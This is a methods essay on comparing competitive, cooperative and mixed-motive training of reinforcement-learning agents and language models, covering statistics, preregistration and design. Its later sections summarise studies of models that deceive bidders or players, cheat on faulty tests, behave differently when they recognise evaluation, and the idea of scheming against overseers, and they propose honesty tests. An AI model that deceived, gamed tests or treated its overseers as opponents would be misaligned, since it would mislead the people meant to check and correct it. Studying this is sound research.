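Before the main runs, the experimenter should test the whole procedure with the penny-matching trial suggested earlier, rewarding one group of learners for a match and the other for a mismatch. Only two sites are open, and each frozen partner goes to the north site in either 80% or 20% of rounds, whatever the learner does.

The two groups face the same problem, except that the labels on the learner's actions are swapped. For any policy in the first group, a policy that always chooses the other site earns the same amount in the second. Both groups must learn the same fact about the partner, so their social-cognition scores should be equal on average. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the procedure, not competition.

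A habit from training could bias the tests. In the box tests described earlier, the right answer is always the box the partner will go to, so learners that gained points by choosing the partner's site might have an advantage. In the main experiment, this would favour cooperative learners, since a zero-sum learner aims one step clockwise of its partner. To prevent this, every learner should answer the tests through a new output layer, and the check will show whether that is enough.

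The experimenter can also check for programming errors with two runs. The second run starts with a copy of the first network in which the connections to the two outputs are swapped, as are the inputs for the learner's own position. If the random numbers that select actions are swapped too, both runs should earn the same reward at each step until rounding errors build up enough to make them differ.

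This check requires partners that don't react. If the main pool contained only food-seekers, the cooperative and zero-sum conditions would also differ only in their labels, since one group would choose the predicted site and the other the next site clockwise. Followers and avoiders react to the learner, so the two groups have different experiences even with identical partners. With a follower, for example, a cooperative learner does best by staying at one site, while a zero-sum learner has to keep moving around the ring.

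### What counts as one observation

Each trained learner takes 600 test trials, but these are not independent pieces of evidence about competition. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat and the learning algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Watching one rat run a maze many times reveals a lot about that rat, but little about how much rats differ. *Why2Speak* (2026) likewise compares reward objectives using independent training runs, rather than individual test examples, as the unit of analysis.

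Suppose that learners' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At a score of about 50%, testing a learner on 600 trials adds a random error of about 2 points, which raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to 10.2. With 6,000 trials, that standard deviation would be 10.0. Adding training runs would therefore help, but adding trials would make little difference.

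When agents train together, the unit of analysis is the whole population. If one learner discovers a convention, its partners learn it too, so their scores will be similar. Suppose each population has four learners and the correlation between any two of their scores is 0.5. The variance of the average over all learners is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if the scores were independent. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6, and a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 21% of the time. The experimenter should average the four scores in each population and treat that average as one data point.

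### How many runs

Let d be the true difference between two conditions, divided by the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d² runs.

Exact calculations give slightly higher numbers. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives 26 per group for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* gives 64 for 0.5. Labash and colleagues used seven runs per group, which would detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more with the same reliability.

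A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are equal, as it may only mean that there were too few runs. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing bounds in advance and testing whether the difference lies between them. In practice, the 90% confidence interval must fall entirely inside the bounds. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs needed per condition for an 80% chance of success is about

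n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²/Δ²,

where Δ is the distance from zero to either bound. This gives 69 for bounds of ±0.5 standard deviations, or 70 by Lakens's exact calculation.

More runs are needed to test an interaction, such as whether the zero-sum group's lead over the cooperative group is larger in populations than with the frozen pool. This is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random error of four groups instead of two, which doubles its variance. Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many runs per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size, or about 128 per group for a size of 0.5. *The ‘No-Way’ Interactions* gives the same minimum for an effect that is present in one condition and absent in another.

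In the yoked groups, the main effect of the learner's reward can be averaged over both kinds of partner, so its standard error is half that of the interaction. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many runs. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) calculates that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction.

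| Aim | Runs needed per group | What 80 runs per group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.8 | 26 | More than enough |
| Detect a difference of 0.5 | 64 | Enough |
| Show equivalence within ±0.5 | 70 | Enough |
| Detect an interaction of 0.5 | About 128 | Detects 0.63 or more |

The margin above 64 and 70 is deliberate. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise using more runs than the calculation gives, because a pilot can underestimate the spread between runs. In one of their examples, an experimenter who needed 17 runs per group might settle for 7 after an unlucky pilot of five runs. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. They also found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two groups of five runs that used the same algorithm.

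A small study can also overestimate average performance by missing rare runs with very low scores. In one task that Patterson and colleagues examined, about 5% of runs ended this way. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 80 runs, the chance is below 2%.

Pairing runs across conditions can reduce some of the noise. Patterson and colleagues recommend starting one run in each condition with the same initial weights and the same sequence of random events in the environment, then analysing the differences within pairs. A correlation of 0.3 between paired scores reduces the number of runs needed by 30%. Long training may erase the correlation, so the figures above assume none. If there is no correlation, a paired test with 80 pairs still loses almost no statistical power. Where runs can't be paired, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't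 assume that the two groups have the same spread.

### What to register beforehand

The experimenter should publish the plan before starting the main runs, because with 11 groups and several tests, one comparison is likely to look impressive by chance. Patterson and colleagues warn against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then searching for a measure on which the favoured algorithm wins.

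The main measure is the percentage of correct choices on false-belief trials, averaged over the cooperative, competitive and neutral versions of the box test. The main comparison is between zero-sum and cooperative populations, tested at the 5% level. The two secondary questions are whether zero-sum and cooperative learners differ when trained with the frozen pool, and whether mixed-motive populations beat both of the others. Each is tested at 2.5%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm on either to 5%. With 80 runs, the frozen-pool comparison still has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. The mixed-motive hypothesis has to pass two tests, so the chance of confirming it is nearer 70%, even if mixed-motive populations lead both others by 0.5. Probe results and all other comparisons are exploratory.

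**Tuning.** The plan should fix the number of settings to try and the number of runs for each, following the tuning rules given earlier. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting this procedure and applying it to the baselines as well. Patterson and colleagues showed why this matters when they repeated a well-known comparison between two algorithms on a simulated running task. The original study used five runs and reported a clear win for the newer algorithm. With 30 runs and proper tuning, the older one was competitive and probably better when neither began with random exploration.

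**Exclusions.** Every run that finishes training counts, including those that learn nothing. If a computer crashes, the experimenter repeats the run from the same starting point. Petran and Edelkamp had only three runs per setting and left one collapsed run out of some comparisons, though they reported the collapse. The agent in that run lacked the prediction module, so leaving it out made their method look less impressive, but a decision made after seeing the results could equally have favoured their method. Patterson and colleagues also caution against statistics that drop the best and worst quarters of runs, since these can hide that an algorithm sometimes fails completely.

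The **smallest effect of interest** sets the bounds for equivalence and should be based on what the scores mean. GraphPad points out that choosing a standard effect size amounts to choosing a standard sample size. Suppose pilot learners trained with partners score 20 percentage points more than solo learners. The experimenter might decide that a difference between rewards is minor if it is less than a quarter of this, or 5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this is the 0.5 standard deviations used above. Where theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably detect.

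With 80 unpaired runs per group and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of a difference is 1.6 points. The main comparison then has three possible outcomes:

- If the observed difference is below about 2.4 points, the groups count as equal.
- If it is above about 3.1 points, they count as different. A difference of 4 points would be statistically significant, but the true effect might still be smaller than the 5 points that matter.
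- If it is in between, the result is undetermined.

The plan should also fix the number of runs. An experimenter who keeps adding runs until the difference is significant will eventually succeed even if there is no real difference. If the result is undetermined, the experimenter should register a second experiment with a larger number of new runs.

### More than one environment

Many runs in the ring game would establish only what competition does in that game. Its effect may differ elsewhere, just as the value of predicting an opponent differed between Petran and Edelkamp's two maps. Even the format of the observations can matter. Labash and colleagues' best agent saw the world and moved relative to its own position and direction, while agents that used a fixed map and compass directions learned the same task much less well.

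In every condition of the ring game, the learner needs to know where its partner will go next. This makes the comparison fair, but it may leave little room for the learner's own reward to matter. The reward may have a larger effect in the job-assignment game described earlier, where a cooperative learner looks for its partner's best job and a zero-sum learner looks for the partner's worst.

Suppose that the true effect of competition varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.3, on the same scale as d. One game with 80 runs per condition estimates the average effect across games with a standard error of

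√(0.3² + 2/80) = 0.34.

More runs can't bring this below 0.3. Four games with 20 runs per condition each use the same total number of runs, and give

√(0.3²/4 + 2/80) = 0.22.

But 20 runs are too few to measure the effect well in any single game. It makes sense to run the full experiment in the ring game and then repeat the main comparison in at least three others. Patterson and colleagues advise choosing each extra environment for a reason, not just to have more of them. The extra games could include the job-assignment game, the circle game, in which a sender and a receiver have different targets, and a version of the ring game with new kinds of partner. The experimenter should also register these games in advance and report the results from all of them.

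### Reading the results

The relabelling check comes first. If the test finds a difference between its two groups, the experimenter should repeat the check with new runs, because a test at the 5% level finds a difference one time in 20 even when nothing is wrong. If the repeat also finds a difference, the experimenter should find the fault before starting the main runs.

In the table below, "higher" means significantly higher on the main measure, and "equal" means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. A "higher" result supports a hypothesis only if the same difference also appears on the neutral version of the test and no other version reverses it.

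| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum learners are higher than cooperative learners both in populations and with the frozen pool, and mixed-motive populations do not beat both others | The competitive hypothesis. The learner's own reward matters even when its partners are the same. |
| Zero-sum learners are higher in populations but equal with the frozen pool, and mixed-motive populations do not beat both others | The competitive hypothesis, with the benefit coming from the partners. The yoked groups show whether saved copies of those partners are enough. |
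| Cooperative populations are higher than zero-sum populations, and mixed-motive populations do not beat both others | The cooperative hypothesis |
| Mixed-motive populations are higher than both others | The mixed-motive hypothesis |
| All three kinds of population are equal, and all are higher than solo learners | None of the three. The result fits the view that any sufficiently complex social life will do. |
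| Zero-sum and cooperative learners are equal in populations but differ with the frozen pool | None of the three. The effects of reward and of live partners may cancel out. |
| No group is higher than solo learners | None. Either the learners learned nothing about others, or the test failed to measure it. |
| The main comparison is undetermined, and mixed-motive populations do not beat both others | None, until a larger experiment settles it |

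## Running the comparison on language models

The learners in the ring game start with random weights, so they learn everything about their partners during the experiment. A language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, in which its developer trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Much of that text describes people guessing at one another's thoughts. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples or rewards. Fine-tuning on a competitive game may therefore change when the model uses what it has already learned about others, rather than teaching it more about them.

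### An ability that predates the experiment

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs without any training on the task. It scored 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it did not depend on recognising the names of famous strategies. Social-cognition tests need a similar precaution, because pretraining text contains many retellings of the Sally-Anne task and a model could pass by remembering the answer.

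Models can also start describing their opponents without any change to their weights. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) ran 20 poker sessions in which three copies of Anthropic's Claude played 100 hands. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. A language model rated the agents' opponent modelling from 0 to 5. Sessions with notes averaged about 3 and sessions without notes scored 0, whether or not the agents had received advice on poker strategy.

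Part of this gap may come from the measure, because the ratings drew on the notes and agents without memory could not write notes. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been little to learn about any of them.

*Social Priors* (2026) gives an example of training that changed a model's actions more than its expectations. Researchers gave models prosocial or antisocial training and then had them play a trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it. The prosocial version of OLMo, an open model, sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average, and the antisocial version sent $1.10. But when asked what would come back if it sent $10, the antisocial version expected $13.20, slightly more than the prosocial version's $12.60. Someone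 who saw only the transfers might conclude that antisocial training had made the model expect less of people.

A language model may be able to work out a partner's belief but not do so unless told to. An experimenter can check for this by giving each test twice, once without a hint and once with an instruction to work out the partner's belief before answering.

| Model | No hint | With the instruction |
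|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 80 |
| After cooperative training | 55 | 81 |
| After zero-sum training | 70 | 82 |

Without a hint to consider what its partner believes, the model scores 15 points higher after zero-sum training than after cooperative training. With the hint, the lead is only 1 point. Zero-sum training has made the model more likely to consider its partner's beliefs, but hardly any better at working them out. If the lead had remained when the hint was given, that would be evidence of a greater ability.

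### One negotiation game with three payoffs

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) is the closest existing comparison. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a game in which two copies of the model divided books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. If a player's share was worth X to it and the partner's share was worth Y to the partner, the player's reward was X + λY. Setting λ to 1 made the game cooperative, 0 kept the original mixed-motive game, and −1 made it zero-sum. In the earlier split, the three rewards are 2C, R1 and 2D.

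In each of up to ten iterations, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to imitate the dialogues that earned above-average rewards.

| Before → after training | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy of itself | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 |
| Average score with humans | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Games with a copy that ended in agreement | 6.8% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 96.4% |
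| Messages that were false or inconsistent | 24% → 4% | 27% → 6% |

The zero-sum model learned to reach agreements with a copy of itself, but it did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to agree with humans. Failing to agree does not necessarily mean that the model understood the other side poorly, because in a zero-sum negotiation one side does better by walking away from any unequal deal.

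Imitating above-average dialogues helps when comparing payoffs because doubling every reward, or adding a constant, doesn't change which dialogues are above average. But the amount of training data can still differ between conditions. At an agreement rate of 6.8%, about 34 of the first 500 games produce a deal. Those games can supply up to 68 above-average dialogues in the cooperative version, where both players can beat the average, but at most 34 in the zero-sum version, where only the winner can. Liao and colleagues therefore also kept zero-sum games that ended in a deal worth zero, so the selection rule differed between conditions.

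*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a larger imbalance. Its researchers trained models towards either the outcome a company preferred or the outcome it owed. The starting model reached the preferred outcome in 10% of attempts and the owed outcome in 49%, so training towards the owed outcome offered far more successes to learn from. The ring game avoids this problem because a guess earns 2 points one time in four in both the cooperative and the zero-sum condition.

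Liao and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement to following the rules and completing more games. They did not find that either successful model had become better at judging its partner. In mixed-motive games with humans, scores rose with training (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation disappeared when the researchers excluded failed negotiations. Cooperative models also often announced their exact values, so their partners did not need to infer them.

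None of the newer studies discussed here repeats this comparison within one game. *MARSHAL* (2025) compares a model trained only on competitive games with one trained on both competitive and cooperative games. The two did about equally well in a competitive debate system, but the model trained only on competitive games did worse in a cooperative system. However, the training games differed in more than their payoffs, and the tests were mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), a method that trains a model to represent its partner's thoughts beat the alternatives in both cooperative and competitive settings, so better partner modelling doesn't seem to require a particular kind of payoff.

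### The same start, and the same amount of change

Every condition should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), because conditions that start from different training stages could differ for that reason alone. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families at three stages: after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. Cooperation fell when the models could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, and in six of the seven families the drop was larger at both later stages than after pretraining alone.

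The experiment also needs a group that trains on a non-social task. GPT-3.5 improved at negotiation largely by learning to submit valid proposals, and that skill would raise its score on almost any test with a similar format. The non-social group could train on choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a box, with the same message format and number of updates as the other groups. The difference between this group's score on the social tests and the starting model's score measures the effect of fine-tuning without a partner.

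All groups should also take a mathematics test. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that a form of game self-play improved models' mathematics and programming. If zero-sum learners gain as much in mathematics as in social cognition, they may simply have become better at reasoning.

Conditions can also differ in how far training moves the model from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives each possible next word w a probability q(w), and the trained model gives it p(w), the divergence is

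KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)),

averaged over many passages. Suppose that there are only two possible words and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. Raising one to 0.6 produces a divergence of 0.02, and raising it to 0.9 produces 0.37.

Training that changes a model a lot can harm its play in ways unrelated to the payoff. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), training a small Qwen model for 240 steps instead of 180 raised its win rate in the training games from 81% to 86%, but lowered it in other games from 54% to 45%. Invalid moves in those other games rose from 5.9% to 8.7%. A condition that changed the model more might therefore score worse because the model made more invalid moves. The study also supports testing with new partners, because the model's win rate in the deceptive role rose from 52% to 74% against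 one opponent model but stayed at 37.5% against another.

Many training methods already include a penalty on KL divergence. The experimenter can choose a target divergence in advance and adjust the penalty during training so that every run ends near the target after the same number of updates. Choosing runs afterwards because their divergences match would bring back the bias from selecting on an outcome of training. The experimenter should also report a comparison without matched divergences, because competition may work partly by changing the model more.

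### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

An experimenter can change a language model's apparent incentive with a sentence in the prompt. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did this in a second experiment, where the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Each program could read its opponent's code. In separate prompts, they told the model to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to use deception where it helped. The games' payoffs and the model's weights stayed the same.

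With the cooperative prompt, the model mostly wrote defences against its opponent's tactics. With the deceptive prompt, it made the most attempts at exploitation, and only the programs it wrote with this prompt used feints often. But these programs did not earn much more than their opponents.

In a simulation where successful types spread, payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game, while cooperative and deceptive populations could each persist in the prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show how strongly an instruction can shape play. Their deceptive prompt asked for the behaviour they then counted, so the results don't show that an incentive to win produces deception.

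To isolate the effect of training, the prompt should be identical in every condition and describe the moves but not the payoffs, so that only the reward differs. A separate experiment can give the starting model each set of payoffs in its prompt, with no training. If the zero-sum prompt raises social-cognition scores as much as zero-sum training does, training may have done little more than make the model treat every game as a contest. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) similarly changed the same open models both by optimising their prompts and by training their weights.

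### Studies of competition that lack a cooperative condition

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and they fine-tuned the model on the winning message. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another language model then checked new messages for misleading or harmful content.

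Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some increases were tiny. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that the paper highlights was from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches, or about 3 more in 1,024.

El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so something other than competition could have caused the differences between them. The competing messages also came from the same model. A seller with no rivals could show customers two drafts, keep the one they preferred, and get the same feedback. So the results are better evidence about the effects of rewarding persuasion than about the effects of competition.

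Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had information about its true abilities, while the client, also a language model, had only the bidders' claims. After a session, a bidder could reflect on the result and rewrite its instructions, but its weights stayed fixed. Where the rules allowed deception, these revisions raised one Qwen model's win rate from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims.

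The six models had already made false claims in 84–94% of single-round bids before any rewriting and without permission to deceive, so most of the deception did not come from adapting to competition. The researchers compared neutral reflection with reflection that favoured honesty or deception, but the bidders were rivals in all three versions.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) pitted 150 Blue agents against 100 Red agents in a simulated New York. Blue agents tried to reach their destinations, while Red agents tried to divert them past billboards. All began as the same small Qwen model and trained over ten rounds. The share of Blue agents that arrived rose from 46.0% to a peak of 57.3%, and the share that passed a billboard never fell below 70.7%. But Blue agents rejected more than 90% of the Red agents' immediate suggestions to visit one. The billboard figure counts every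 visit, whatever its cause, so it may be a poor measure of manipulation. A version with helpful Red agents would show how many visits happen without any attempt to divert the Blue agents.

The table suggests a cooperative condition for each study that could have one.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Possible cooperative condition |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | The model's weights | Reward messages that lead people to the choice they would make with all the facts |
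| Ying and colleagues | The bidder's written instructions | Both bidders share the fee if the client picks the better-qualified one |
| Sinha and colleagues | The weights of both groups | Red agents earn points when Blue agents arrive without passing a billboard |
| Lin and Hou | Memory and poker advice | None, since poker is zero-sum and its common part is always zero |

A cooperative condition from another game would not be an adequate substitute, because a model's behaviour can vary widely between games. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models play six games and announce their moves before making them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97% of the time in one game and 15% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99%.

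A false announcement does not always serve a selfish aim. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This left all of them better off than at the game's equilibrium, with an average payoff of 2.99 instead of 2.

### Loaded words, lenient judges and recognisable tests

Words such as "opponent" and "teammate" can suggest an incentive that the payoffs don't contain. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a game that split a resource between two agents in proportion to their bids. When prompted to maximise their immediate profit, the agents settled at the equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. When the prompt included the point that everyone would save money by bidding less, they cooperated, although the rules and payoffs were the same.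 If both bid 0.1, for example, each earns 0.9.

A neutral prompt avoids some of this. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a template that calls the game a "Two-Player Decision Task" and randomly labels the actions Circle and Square. But it also labels one payoff "Opponent payoff", where "other player's payoff" would be more neutral. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tests reworded prompts with the same game and payoffs, which helps check whether a result depends on one phrasing.

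The size of the payoffs in a prompt can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank. Claude 3.5 Haiku tried to maximise penalties it should have minimised when the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size and the instructions were in Vietnamese. Experimenters who rescale rewards to equalise their spread should therefore keep the new numbers out of the prompt.

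If a language model awards the points as judge, the learner may discover what sounds convincing to that judge, so the reward should come from the game's rules wherever possible. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates two skills that a judge might confuse. One training condition mainly rewards working out other players' hidden roles, and another mainly rewards changing their votes or suspicions. An experiment on social cognition should likewise score these skills separately.

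Judges are also unreliable on some questions. Sinha and colleagues asked three language models to rate the same 200 journeys. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.65 on whether an agent headed for its goal, but only 0.20 on whether it had resisted manipulation. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two models agreed closely when they rated the poker agents' notes, even though the notes described opponents little better than chance.

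A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) includes a condition with a notice in the prompt that the model is being evaluated. An experimenter could add such a notice to half of each group's tests. If the notice changes zero-sum learners' scores more than cooperative learners', the gap between the groups depends partly on whether the models recognise that they are being tested.

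If the notice changes nothing, recognising the test may not matter, or the models may have recognised it already. To investigate, the experimenter can ask fresh copies of the models how likely a transcript is to come from a test. Excluding the learners that answer "very likely" would be a mistake, because training may have affected their answers.

Some models may also refuse to deceive a partner in a test, much as some two-year-olds refused to take a forbidden toy. The experimenter should record refusals separately from wrong answers. A model has less reason to refuse if it only has to predict what its partner will do.

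### A model of causal design

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only with a forbidden trick. The 17 preregistered experiments varied what agents saw of their teammates' work. They did not vary payoffs, but the same method suits experiments that do.

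When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. But the team instructions also contained a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, so the difference could not be attributed to teamwork alone. When Vaid tested the sentence separately, 30 of 68 agents working alone with it cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. A stray sentence in the instructions for one payoff condition could create an equally misleading result.

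Other experiments showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. When a record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line about an audit reversing that decision cut this to 68%. Vaid also tested whether the influence lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Tests of a fine-tuned model should likewise begin in a new conversation, so that any difference comes from its weights and not from an earlier game still in its context.

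Vaid's measurement method is worth copying too. A program flagged suspicious code, then language models read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. The models weren't told the experimental condition. Vaid used simulations to choose the sample sizes and recorded predictions before each experiment.

Because the weights never changed, Vaid could count each agent session as an observation. In a study of fine-tuning, the observations have to be training runs, which take far more compute. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* uses three runs per training method. With three runs in each of two conditions, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 3 standard deviations.

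Small models make larger samples practical. El and Zou fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights by training a small set of added weights in a single pass through the data. At that scale, an experimenter could run the payoff comparison 80 times per condition. But all runs from one checkpoint share the same pretraining, so even 80 runs would not show whether the result holds for other models. *Social Priors* found effects in Qwen that did not appear in OLMo. As with games, spreading the runs across checkpoints, for instance 20 from each of four, would give a better estimate of the average effect.

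## What the results would say about scheming

The experiments described so far could show that competitive training makes an agent better at modelling others, but not that the agent schemes. A learner that passes a false-belief test shows only that it can track a belief. A system schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers do not share while appearing to comply. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition by Joe Carlsmith, under which such a system behaves as intended when it believes it is being trained or tested, and pursues its own goals at other times.

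### Four premises

Several researchers have suspected a link between competition and deception. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, concluded that deception is especially likely to emerge in systems trained to win games with a social element, such as poker and Diplomacy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that competitive training could select for traits like dishonesty and spite, as evolution may have done in humans. An argument from competitive training to scheming needs four premises:

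1. Competition improves social cognition more than matched cooperative training does.
2. The improvement extends from the agent's partners in the game to its developers and evaluators.
3. Competitive training also makes the agent more inclined to use this ability against them.
4. The inclination survives later training, including training meant to make the agent honest.

The ring-game experiment tests only whether competition improves social cognition. Even on that question, the evidence from language models is mixed. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* found that rewarding models only for winning or losing did not reliably teach them to play hidden-role games, probably because the final result is a sparse and noisy signal. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* found large gains from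 the same kind of reward after training its models on examples of winning play. Neither study had a matched cooperative condition.

The four premises describe only one route to scheming. A model that already understands people well needs no further skill to deceive them, so a change in its inclinations could be enough to make it scheme. An agent might also learn to scheme without ever facing an opponent.

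### Capability and disposition

An agent's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* draws this distinction but notes that the two are not fully independent, since an agent may become deceptive only once it can deceive others reliably.

A cooperative agent may model others just as well as a competitive one and have no learned reason to mislead them. If it notices that its partner in the kitchen has not seen an empty pot, it earns reward by filling the pot itself. A competitive agent earns reward by exploiting what its rival has missed, but it may learn to do this only inside the game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) discusses an agent that wins hidden-role games by manipulating the other players' estimates of who has which role. The agent's method requires a fixed set of players,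 identifiable roles and a short list of visible actions, so it can't deceive anyone elsewhere. The same is true of Solly, a program that learned to bluff at Liar's Poker through self-play. Language models can use what they learn in far more situations, so they may also deceive people outside the game.

How often current models deceive doesn't depend only on how capable they are. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose between four rooms, three with food and one that took away a point. One agent knew which room was harmful, and the others did not know that anyone had this information. The informed agent could earn the maximum score honestly, and nobody told it to deceive. Each of eight frontier models played this role 49 times. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. More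 capable models from the same developer were not consistently more honest.

These rates depend on a broad definition of deception, which includes staying silent while another agent heads for the harmful room. They also fell sharply in six of the eight models when the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was harmful. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model generally tends to mislead on purpose.

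*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a similar split between ability and inclination. Models from different developers had become similarly good at competing, but differed widely in how much they cooperated. GPT-5 Mini, for example, defected 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. The paper attributes the similarity to the mathematics and logic in the models' shared pretraining text, and the differences to how each developer fine-tunes its models.

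An experimenter should measure both an agent's capability to deceive and its disposition to do so. To test capability, the experimenter can reward the agent for misleading someone and see how often it succeeds. To test disposition, the experimenter can let the agent choose whether to mislead. If an agent can't deceive even when rewarded for it, its honesty in the second test is only weak evidence that it is disposed to be honest.

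### From game partners to overseers

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three audiences that a model might deceive: developers during training, evaluators during testing, and users after release. None of them is much like an opponent in a game. An evaluator can read a complete record of what the agent did and compare it with records from many copies of the agent, and a developer can retrain it. An agent can learn to predict where a rival will look for food without learning which mistakes an evaluator will notice.

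The hidden-role games in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games* provide some evidence of transfer, but only to new players. Skill at reading others transferred better than skill at misleading them. When the model's task was to find the hidden players, its win rate against an unfamiliar opponent rose from 41% to 57% after reinforcement learning. There was no such gain in the deceptive role.

A direct test would adapt the neutral prediction test by asking agents from each condition to predict an evaluator's behaviour. Suppose one reviewer reads only the final answer to a problem and another also checks the working. The agent would see several flawed solutions and predict which flaws each reviewer will catch. In the ring game, an inspector could visit some of the sites after each round, and the learner would predict which ones. This would show whether the learner's skill extends to an agent with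 a new role, though an inspector in a gridworld is a poor stand-in for a developer.

### Three tests of honesty

An experimenter can test whether competition makes agents more inclined to deceive by giving them information that a listener needs and recording what they pass on. The agents should face three kinds of listener.

| Listener | Situation | What more deception after competitive training would suggest |
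|---|---|---|
| A neutral third party | A stranger asks for a fact, and the answer doesn't affect the agent's reward | A habit of misleading others even when there is nothing to gain |
| An ally | The two share a reward, but the agent can earn a private bonus by withholding something | Less loyalty once interests diverge |
| Someone who scores the agent's work | The agent reports on a task it has only partly finished | A readiness to treat overseers as opponents |

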